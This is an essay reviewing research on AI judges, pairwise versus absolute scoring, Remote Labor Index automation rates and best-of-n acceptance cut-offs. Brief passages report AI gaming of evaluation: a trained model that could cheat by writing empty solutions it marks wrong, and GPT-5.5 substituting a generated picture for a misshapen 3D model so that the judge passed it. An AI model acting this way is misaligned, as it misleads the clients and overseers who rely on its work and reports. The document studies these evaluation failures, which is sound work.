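Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found similar clustering in 480 scores by GPT-4.1-nano, 61% of which were exactly 0.85. Sood argues for using such a judge to compare outputs rather than to measure their quality, but notes that winning comparisons is not enough for safety thresholds or other absolute guarantees. There is little evidence that this judge can pick the better of two answers close in quality. When its separate scores for two answers to the same prompt differed, the higher-scoring answer was the one GPT-5 judged better in 22 of 26 pairs. But 18 of those pairs included a deliberately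 unhelpful answer, and the scores matched GPT-5's judgment in all 18. They matched in only four of the other eight, which is no better than guessing, although a judge this weak on single pairs may still rank whole models well.

### When every solution is wrong

Singh and colleagues open their case for pairwise checking with a comparison that uses only problems for which the model had written both correct and incorrect solutions. This is a sensible way to test selection but, like within-task accuracy, it cannot show whether the judge notices when every solution is wrong. The full benchmark results include problems with no correct solution, but they cannot show this either, because any choice on those problems counts as a failure. A judge that recognised that every solution was wrong would get no credit.

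The formula for $\mu$ also uses only the difference between the judge's scores for two solutions. If the scores are 9 and 7, the first solution wins with a weight of 2/9. It wins with the same weight if they are 4 and 2, even though the lower scores suggest that neither solution works. A set of 16 wrong solutions can therefore produce a winner with the same rating as the winner of a set of 16 correct ones. On SWE-bench Lite, the method chose a winner for each of the 300 issues, and about 200 of the winners did not resolve their issue.

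Singh and colleagues also trained a model to write and check solutions at the same time. The model was given two solutions together, but its reward depended on an absolute score for each. It was rewarded only for scoring a correct solution at 0.8 or more, or an incorrect one at 0.2 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. With this training and pairwise checking, the model solved 53.9% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with 47.4% for a model the researchers trained to score solutions separately.

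However, Singh and colleagues included at least one correct solution in every training pair, because pairs of incorrect solutions could lead the model to cheat by writing empty solutions that it could easily mark as wrong. A model trained this way could learn that if one solution is wrong, the other must be right, which would make it a poor judge of pairs in which both are wrong. Testing it on such pairs would show whether this happened.

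### Noticing a fault and choosing the output anyway

Comparing two answers directly can also make a judge worse at picking the better one. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on two sets of paired answers. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers by language models, while LLMBar-Adversarial pairs an answer that follows the instructions with one that looks impressive but doesn't follow them. The judges either scored each answer separately or chose between the two, and the researchers measured how often the result matched the human verdict.

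| Judge | Adversarial, scored alone | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, scored alone | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge did better with comparisons on ordinary answers and with separate scores on adversarial ones. Different scoring rules explain some of this contrast. The researchers averaged over the scores a judge might have given on the adversarial set, which breaks ties, but used the single score it gave on the ordinary set, which made ties more likely. On the adversarial set, the harm from comparing was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4o, and it may be smaller still for the judges of late 2026.

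Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had led to the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. A judge that had to reject any answer with such a fault could have used that information.

Jeong and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge analyse each answer separately, then compare the two using both analyses. On the adversarial set, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%. When the judge saw both answers while writing the same kind of analysis, accuracy rose only to 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from analysing the answers separately. On ordinary answers, the method lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%.

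These results may be consistent with Hsee's, even though students who saw both dinner sets were less distracted by a few broken pieces. In both cases, comparison may shift a judge's attention away from faults that are either present or absent and towards differences of degree. Hsee and colleagues point out that people can easily judge a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a vase is broken, without a comparison. Other attributes, such as the number of intact pieces or the polish of an answer, stand out more when there is something to compare them with. The shift helps when the fault is minor, as with the broken cups, but does harm when the fault should rule the output out. Many of the requirements in an acceptance bar are yes-or-no attributes, and failing one of these should rule the output out.

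### Poor outputs that draw with the best

Some models struggle to tell very good outputs from very bad ones in either format. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to judge whether passages answered search queries. Human assessors had already graded the passages. When the models labeled each passage relevant or not, they overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

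Yu and colleagues then had the models choose between two passages, and repeated each comparison with the order reversed. If a model changed its choice, they counted the result as a tie. Nearly a third of the comparisons between one of the best passages for a query and an unacceptable one were ties. When the models made the same choice in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

Yu and colleagues describe these ties as overrating the unacceptable passage, but a model that underrated the best passage, or often chose whichever passage came first, would produce the same result. The separate verdicts are better evidence of overrating because they show that the models' mistakes were mostly in one direction.

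In about three-quarters of the ties, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, even though the two choices contradicted each other. Reversing the order is therefore a better test of a comparison than checking the judge's confidence.

### Matching the format to the decision

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) argue in *CriterAlign* that a judge's format should match the verdict it has to predict. They wanted to predict which of two programs people would prefer. Asking the judge directly which program was better matched the human verdict 60.4% of the time. A common alternative, scoring each program separately on a list of criteria and comparing the totals, was less accurate.

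In CriterAlign, the judge instead compares the two programs on each criterion. If they tie on one, the system replaces it with more specific criteria that might separate them. It also discards any verdict that changes when the programs swap places. The judge then weighs the remaining verdicts, using guidance drawn from earlier cases in which it disagreed with people. Accuracy rose to 66.3%, and both the pairwise criteria and the guidance contributed to the gain.

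This design suits predicting preferences but would be risky for deciding whether to accept a program. If both programs have the same security hole, they tie on security, and the system moves on to finer differences. Li and colleagues had already removed a similar distinction from the data by following the benchmark's rule of counting ambiguous failures as ties. By the same principle of matching the format to the decision, a judge that has to accept or reject programs should check each one separately against the requirements.

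Pairwise comparison therefore helps most when one of the candidates will be used regardless, when the candidates differ mainly in degree, or when scores given separately cluster near the top of the scale. It can hide a failure when all the candidates share a fault, because the fault doesn't affect which one is preferred, or when an impressive output breaks a requirement that a plainer one meets.

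If the checks are reliable, both problems can be avoided by checking every candidate against the requirements and then comparing only those that pass. Checking only the winner of a comparison takes fewer checks, but it can miss a less impressive candidate that would have passed. Either way, someone has to test the checks, since a model that gives 10 out of 10 to at least eight wrong solutions will let most of them through.

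## Ranking systems correctly while misstating how often they succeed

People choosing between AI systems, like people judging single outputs, need to know both which is better and whether it is good enough. The best system in a ranking may still produce few outputs that anyone would accept, and a judge that ranks systems well may be far off in estimating how often each one succeeds.

### Two measures in the Remote Labor Index

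*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures both how AI agents rank and how often their work is acceptable. It contains 240 freelance projects, including animated videos, floor plans, data analysis and web games. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and a version completed by a professional. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the whole project.

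The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and would be accepted by a reasonable client. Three evaluators compare the two pieces of work and decide by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but some work satisfied the checklist and still fell short of professional standards, especially in design.

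The second measure, an *Elo score*, comes from comparisons between agents. Evaluators look at two agents' work on the same project and judge which is closer to being acceptable and which has the higher overall quality. The work closer to being acceptable wins, unless both are acceptable, in which case the one with higher overall quality wins. Elo scores are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, and a 400-point gap means the higher-scoring agent has 10-to-1 odds of winning. Mazeika and colleagues set the professionals' score at 1,000.

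Elo scores can rise while the automation rate stays at zero. Suppose a client orders an eight-minute video. An older agent delivers eight seconds, and a newer one delivers all eight minutes, but with childish drawings. The newer agent wins the comparison, but the client would reject both videos. If the newer agent won 76% of its comparisons with the older one, its Elo score would be 200 points higher, even if clients rejected everything both agents made.

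The first results were close to this.

| Agent (2025) | Elo score | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 0.8% |

Manus scored 98 Elo points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means it would win about 64% of their comparisons. But Manus completed only six of the 240 projects, and Gemini two. ChatGPT agent ranked third on Elo and fifth on projects completed. It completed only two fewer projects than Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference in order may be due to chance.

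Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the Elo scores that agents were improving steadily. The ranking of these six agents supports that only loosely, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, came fourth.

Fixing the professionals' score at 1,000 anchors the Elo scale, but only weakly, because the anchor depends on so few successes. A gap of 491 points implies that Manus would beat a professional about 6% of the time, which is more than twice the share of projects on which it at least matched the professional's work.

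Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on whether work passed, and 56.9% of the time when they chose between two agents or called them equal. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the work failed, and two people who each passed a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. Evaluators directly contradicted each other about which agent was better only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited all the work that evaluators had passed, which guards against false acceptances but not false rejections.

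### The rates in 2026

Automation rates are no longer near zero. The July 2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figures, which Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
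| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise between the first two dates. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July 2026 the limit was $50 ($150 for Fable 5), and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it.

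Leading a ranking does not guarantee acceptable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them were at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

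### Matching a professional and being acceptable

GDPval reports how often a model's work beats or ties a professional's. This differs from an acceptance rate because the professional's work may be well above the standard for acceptance or below it.

| Model's work | At least as good as the professional's | Worse than the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 30 | 25 |
| Not acceptable | 10 | 35 |

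The win-or-tie rate is 40%, but 55% of the work is acceptable. The rate leaves out 25 usable pieces that were worse than a professional's, and it includes 10 unusable ones that matched or beat a professional's poor work. Professionals sometimes produce unacceptable work too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code that their projects had already merged.

The Remote Labor Index requires both conditions, so its automation rate here would be 30%. The benchmark uses only professional work that successfully completed each project, which should keep the bottom-left group small. But the evaluators' scale has no option for work that is acceptable though slightly worse than the professional's, so they have to either fail it or treat it as equal.

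In 2025 the best model on GDPval won or tied on nearly half of the tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 2.5%. The tasks were also very different, so different standards for success cannot explain most of that gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves design, video and 3D models.

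### An automated judge that accepted too much

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an AI agent that opens both pieces of work in the relevant software, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the AI's work is acceptable. Its developers tuned a single threshold on four older models so that the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. They then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

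| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. Yet its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but cannot replace people in measuring absolute capability.

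The high correlation is modest evidence that the judge ranks models well, because there were few models to rank and people accepted the older ones' projects at similar rates. The judge clearly placed the two new models above the rest but barely separated them from each other. It accepted about two more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while people accepted five more.

The judge would have done badly at deciding whether to accept individual pieces of work. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, while people accepted 15. Even if the judge's acceptances included all 15, at least 28 of the 43 would have been wrong. By the same reasoning, at least 25 of its 45 acceptances for Opus 4.8 would have been wrong.

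The Center for AI Safety attributes the failure to how hard the work is to inspect. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, but today's agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

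The AI critic that helped agents revise their work probably had the same weakness. Agents revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out, and Fable 5 had enough budget to finish most projects. People accepted only 15.8% of the results, so the critic must have approved much work that people later rejected.

### How a tuned judge can go wrong

A simple formula shows what must have changed. Let $p$ be the share of a model's work that is truly acceptable and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. Let $s$ be the share of good work that the judge passes and $f$ the share of bad work that it passes. Then

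$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

The first term counts correct acceptances and the second counts false ones. The Center for AI Safety does not report $s$ or $f$, so for illustration, suppose the judge passes 80% of good work from every model. The reported rates then determine $f$.

| Models | $p$ | $q$ | $f$, if $s = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 13.8% |
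| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 13.2% |

If $f$ had stayed at 0.4%, the judge would have accepted about 5.4% of GPT-5.5's work and 7.0% of Opus 4.8's, slightly less than people did. The overestimates therefore imply that the judge became much more likely to pass bad work.

This conclusion does not depend on the figure of 80%. For the older models, $f$ was at most about 3.1%, even if every acceptance was a mistake. For the newer models, it was at least 11%, even if the judge accepted all their good work. So $f$ more than tripled, whatever the value of $s$. A likely reason is that the newer models' failures looked more like successes.

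Tuning the threshold could not have revealed the problem, because it only made the judge's total match the human total. A judge that accepted a random 3.3% of the work would match it perfectly. To find out whether a judge accepts the right work, developers have to compare its verdicts with people's on individual projects, and repeat the comparison for each new model, since its failures may look different.

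The judge ranked the models correctly because its errors happened to favour the better ones. Errors that favour a worse model can reverse the ranking. Suppose the judge still accepts 80% of acceptable work ($s = 0.8$). One model does acceptable work 10% of the time, and its failures are obvious, so the judge accepts only 0.4% of them ($f = 0.004$). Overall, the judge accepts 8.4% of this model's work. A second model does acceptable work only 5% of the time, but its failures are convincing enough that the judge accepts 14% of them ($f = 0.14$). The judge accepts 17.3% of the second model's work and ranks it first.

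For the same reason, anyone comparing Fable 5.2's 41.3% with the earlier human-graded rates needs to know who graded it, which Hinchcliffe does not mention.

### When verdicts reveal the order but not the rates

In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out what can be learned from a judge's verdicts when nobody has checked them against correct verdicts. With unlimited data, pass-or-fail verdicts determine the true order of the models if the judge has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to pass good work than bad.

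The formula above shows why. Rearranged, it becomes

$$q = f + (s-f)\,p.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model and $s$ is larger than $f$, then a higher $p$ always means a higher $q$. The model with the higher judged rate is therefore better, even if nobody knows $s$ or $f$. But calculating $p$ from $q$ requires knowing both. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of model X's work and 20% of model Y's. Each of these judges would produce those results.

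| Good work passed ($s$) | Bad work passed ($f$) | True rate of X | True rate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| 25% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

Y is better in every row, but its true rate could be 15% or 80%. So if the judge's error rates are unknown, even absolute verdicts may show only which system is better. Adding more judges with unknown error rates does not generally help. Vossler and colleagues note an exception. If a judge passes everything from one model and nothing from another, and its error rates are the same for both, it must be perfect.

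Judges often favour their own outputs, which breaks the first condition. The correct order can still be recovered if each judge treats all other models alike and there are at least two such judges and four models. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index broke the condition more seriously. Its error rates differed between older and newer models, so the theory did not guarantee that it would rank them correctly.

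With three or more possible scores, even the order can be impossible to determine. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Model | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Average if the judge is always right | Average if the judge gives 1 to a quarter of answers that deserve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Y | 40 | 15 | 45 | 2.05 | 2.10 |

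If the judge is always right, Y is slightly better. If the judge is harsh on middling answers, all 20 of X's lowest scores should have been 2s, but only five of Y's 40 lowest scores should have been, so X is better. The judge treats both models alike in each case, and more answers would not show which case is real. Vossler and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever there are three or more scores. When two models' scores are very far apart, the order may still be clear. Otherwise, ranking them requires outside knowledge about the judge's errors.

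### Weak judges that rank models well

Comparisons can recover an accurate ranking even when the judge knows very little about the subject. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested this on five sets of questions with known answers, ranking between 10 and 27 models on each. The judge saw two models' answers to the same question, but not the correct answer, and chose the one it was more confident in. Remeli and Hardt converted these choices into Bradley–Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy. They also had the judge label each answer separately as correct or incorrect.

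Comparisons by the small model gpt-oss-20b ordered 91% to 94% of model pairs correctly on four of the five sets. The fifth set, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of them correctly. Its comparisons still ordered 80% of the pairs correctly on that set, while its separate verdicts ordered 62% correctly. Guessing would get 50% right.

A simplified model shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose that when exactly one answer is correct, the judge picks it with probability $a$, and that otherwise it picks at random. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first wins with probability

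$$\tfrac12 + \left(a-\tfrac12\right)(p_1-p_2).$$

If $a$ is only slightly above one half, the more accurate model wins slightly more than half the time, so enough comparisons will identify it. But for a given $a$, the win rate depends only on the difference between the two models' accuracies, much as the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores. Accuracies of 95% and 85% therefore produce the same win rate as 15% and 5%. Remeli and Hardt warn that their method "does not detect collective incompetence" for this reason.

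The advantage of comparisons depends on the judge. When the much stronger model o3 judged SimpleQA, separate verdicts did slightly better than comparisons. Averaged over all five sets, the two methods did about equally well. Comparisons did better with three of the four weak judges. The exception was Google's gemma-3-27b-it, whose mistakes in separate verdicts happened to line up with the true ranking.

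Real judges also do not pick at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. Such ties made up about 58% of the comparisons, and using only these, Remeli and Hardt still ordered 84% of model pairs correctly. This was partly because some models kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer. When the researchers added such repetition to one answer in a tie, o3's chance of choosing that answer fell from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect.

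The judge penalized repetition, which helped it rank models correctly because less accurate models repeated themselves more. A developer could therefore raise a model's rank without making it more accurate by training it to stop after its answer. Remeli and Hardt did not test either models trained to win comparisons or open-ended work such as the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where a polished picture can make a useless 3D model look good.

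## Choosing the best candidate, or none

Best-of-n, the usual way to choose among candidates, has three steps.

1. Generate n candidates for the task, each independently of the others.
2. Have the judge score every candidate, or compare the candidates with one another.
3. Return the candidate that comes first, breaking ties at random.

Anthropic used best-of-n in the "high compute" mode of Claude 4, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues note in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025). Best-of-n has no step that compares the winner with the acceptance bar, so it returns the least bad candidate even if all n fail, just as the V1 tournaments produced a winner for every software issue.

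On hard tasks, even the best candidate can often fall short of the bar. If each candidate independently has a probability $p$ of meeting the bar, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2% and 16 candidates, that is 72%, so even a perfect ranker would return a failing output on 72% of such tasks.

An average success rate can hide how many tasks the model almost never solves. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

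### Why retrying does not make a check more reliable

The obvious remedy is to check each candidate against the required standard and keep generating until one passes. If the check passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, the probability that a passing output is good again depends on the share of candidates that are good.

| Per 1,000 candidates | 70% are good | 2% are good |
|---|---|---|
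| Good and passed | 630 | 18 |
| Bad and passed | 30 | 98 |
| Share of passed candidates that are good | 95% | 16% |

On the hard task, bad candidates outnumber good ones by 49 to 1, so even a 10% error rate lets through far more bad candidates than good ones.

Retrying leaves the share at 16%. Each attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix, so a candidate that passes on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be good than one that passes on the first. Let $T$ be the share of good outputs that pass, $F$ the share of bad outputs that pass, and $s = Tp + F(1-p)$ the share of all outputs that pass. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a good output within n attempts is

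$$\frac{Tp}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big).$$

The fraction is the share of passed outputs that are good, and the bracket is the chance that anything passes. More attempts increase only the bracket.

| Attempts allowed on the hard task | Returns a good output | Returns a bad output | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 59.9% | 29.1% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |

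Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), pointed out that no amount of computation can overcome this limit. They had models write short programs, checked them with a benchmark's original tests, and then used a much larger set of tests to determine which were actually correct.

As they allowed more attempts, a growing share of the programs that passed were wrong. Each attempt is independent of the last, but easy tasks produce a pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where false passes are more common. Suppose half of a system's tasks are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. After one attempt at each, 84% of the outputs that pass are good, but if the system retries until every task has a pass, the share falls to 55%.

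Stroebl and colleagues also tested penalties for mistakes, giving one point for returning a correct program and nothing for returning none. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero. The rule for setting acceptance bars explains why. With a four-point penalty, returning an output raises the expected score only if the output is more than 80% likely to be good, and on the hard task above, an output that passes is only 16% likely to be good.

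### What can raise the limit

A judge that gives graded scores can do better than 16% by using a higher cut-off. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n with more and more candidates, and retrying with a higher and higher cut-off, approach the same accuracy. This limit depends on the judge's very highest scores. If those scores are $L$ times as common among good outputs as among bad ones, the limit is

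$$\frac{Lp}{Lp + 1 - p}.$$

The pass-or-fail check above has $L = 9$, which gives 16% on the hard task. A judge with $L = 50$ would reach 51%.

Trials with few candidates do not reveal this limit, because accuracy then depends mostly on whether the judge can weed out the worst ones. A judge may do that well yet give its highest scores to convincing mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show two judges that performed alike with few candidates and very differently with many. Accuracy also depends on the subject. In Iyengar's data, the answer that a combination of judges scored highest was right 86% to 93% of the time on a set of mathematics problems. On hard science questions it was right about 43% of the time, slightly less often than an answer chosen at random from those a single judge had accepted.

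Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen member of a group of eight AI judges. On the science questions, the majority vote raised the share of tasks with a correct final answer by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidates. On the mathematics problems, it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The majority vote passed 2.6% more of the correct answers there, but also 5.2% more of the wrong ones.

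A stronger model raises $p$, but its mistakes may be harder to catch. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a benchmark's tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had found that a program that passes is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are correct.

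Sometimes it is best to stop attempting a task. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) notes that after $k$ attempts at a task, one more adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of tasks solved, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This gain is largest when $p = 1/(k+1)$, so a sixteenth attempt helps most on tasks that the model solves about one time in 16, and adds almost nothing on tasks that it always or never solves. On the hardest set of tasks, Bae used a related model's past results to avoid hopeless tasks, which raised the share solved from 14% to 27% with the same number of attempts. The improvement nearly disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers.

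### Letting annotators reject every candidate

All these methods need a check for whether a candidate is good enough. Rho and Lee build one into the reward model by giving annotators who compare candidates the extra option of rejecting them all.

In their model, an annotator values each candidate $y$ for task $x$ at $\tilde R(x,y)$ plus a random error. Rejecting everything is worth $C(x)$ plus a random error, where $C(x)$ is how good an output must be before the annotator would rather have it than nothing. It may be high for a factual question and low for a creative one. The annotator takes the option with the highest value. If the errors follow the distribution that underlies the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing candidate $y_i$ is

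$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{\tilde R(x,y_i)}}{e^{C(x)} + \sum_j e^{\tilde R(x,y_j)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$, and writing $R(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - C(x)$, gives

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The second formula has the same form as Frick and colleagues' formula for "both are bad" votes. Dividing $P(y_i)$ by $P(\text{reject all})$ and taking the logarithm leaves $R(x,y_i)$, so the annotators' choices determine the reward completely. A task offset, which cancels in ordinary comparisons, would now change the predicted rate at which annotators reject everything. The reward is positive exactly when $\tilde R(x,y)$ exceeds $C(x)$, which means that the output is good enough for its task, so a cut-off of zero can be used for every task.

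| Rewards of two candidates | Better one wins an ordinary comparison | Annotators reject both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 24% |
| −1 and −3 | 88% | 71% |

Annotators shown a single output with a reward of zero would accept it half the time. If mistakes are serious enough to require 90% confidence, the cut-off should be $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

Developers can also shift the zero point by accident. If annotators often reject every candidate, developers may discard some of those cases to balance the data. Rho and Lee give a formula for the resulting error. Discarding half of the rejections raises every reward by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so an output with a true reward of −0.5 would appear to pass.

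A weakness of the model is that it treats the errors for different candidates as independent, so each extra candidate is another chance for a poor output to seem acceptable. If every candidate has a reward of −1, the formula predicts that annotators will reject a set of two 58% of the time but a set of ten only 21% of the time. Real annotators who see ten versions of the same bad answer may well reject them all. Rho and Lee accept that similar candidates would need a more complex model.

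### Why the cut-off should rise with n

Zero would be the right cut-off if the reward model's scores were exact. But they are estimates, and best-of-n picks the highest one, which favours candidates the reward model has overrated. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a bad one scores above zero.

Rho and Lee's remedy is to raise the cut-off as n grows. They generated 150 outputs for each of 500 tasks and kept the tasks where a statistical test showed that fewer than 5% of outputs would score above zero. In practice, this meant that at most one of the 150 did. Let $G(r)$ be the share of all the scores on these hard tasks that are at or below $r$. The highest of n scores is at or below $r$ with probability $G(r)^n$, so they chose the cut-off $\tau_n$ that satisfies

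$$G(\tau_n)^n = G(0).$$

With this cut-off, the chance that at least one of n candidates passes is the same as the chance that a single candidate passes with a cut-off of zero. Suppose 1% of outputs on hard tasks score above zero. With 32 candidates and a cut-off of zero, at least one passes 28% of the time. To bring that chance back to 1%, the cut-off must be so high that only about 0.03% of outputs exceed it. Rho and Lee's cut-offs were 0.260 for 4 candidates, 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

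This method relies on the reward model to identify the hard tasks. If the model wrongly scores many bad outputs for a task above zero, the task will not count as hard, and the cut-offs will not reflect those mistakes.

### What the experiment found

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A language model with 270 million parameters continued the openings of reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier labelled it positive. With a cut-off of zero, false acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate per task to 210 with best-of-32, even though the average quality of the chosen outputs also rose.

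Their "alignment guardrail" generated 16 candidates and returned the best one if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it generated 16 more and returned the best of all 32 only if it scored above 0.748. This reduced false acceptances to 63. The paper describes 1,000 test tasks, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.

| Method, with up to 32 candidates | Bad outputs returned | Good outputs withheld |
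|---|---|---|
| Always return the winner | 387 | 0 |
| Return it if it scores above 0 | 210 | 74 |
| Guardrail with rising cut-offs | 63 | 548 |

The top row follows from the published counts, since best-of-n without a cut-off returns every winner. A cut-off of zero stopped nearly half of the bad winners. Compared with that cut-off, the guardrail prevented 147 more false acceptances but caused 474 more false rejections. The guardrail is therefore worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false rejection.

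The same procedure can save time instead. With a cut-off of zero after each batch of 16, the average time per task fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but false acceptances rose slightly, to 225.

The experiment is a favourable test. Rho and Lee simulated the annotators by adding random errors to the classifier's scores, and these were exactly the kind of error their model assumes. They also gave rejection the same value on every task, so the experiment did not test whether the reward model can learn a bar that varies between tasks, which is the main attraction of $C(x)$. Film-review sentiment is also a single, simple quality, whereas many real outputs have to meet a list of requirements.

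### Other ways to anchor the scale

A reference output that is just good enough can also serve as an anchor, but someone has to find or produce one for each task. Zhao and colleagues show a way to use references that takes less work when all the items share one scale. They had an AI model compare 50 paintings with one another, then compared each new painting with ten of those 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair.

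However, these comparisons do not show what score counts as good enough. Zhao and colleagues rescaled the results so that the lowest painting scored about 1.2 out of 5 and the highest about 4.8. The best painting would still score about 4.8 if every painting in the collection were poor.

A few absolute labels can supply the missing standard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that scores outputs from 1 to 9. It was trained on both comparisons and labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which correspond to the top, middle and bottom thirds of the scale. On one test, adding the labels reduced calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. Ranking improved on two benchmarks but mostly got worse on two others. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, which an AI model produced and people lightly corrected.

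The labels did not remove the least-bad problem. In a test on role-playing, each question had 5 to 10 responses, and about 69% of all responses were bad. The best version of the reward model still ranked a bad response first on 41% of the questions. The result does not show how many of those questions had a better response to choose.

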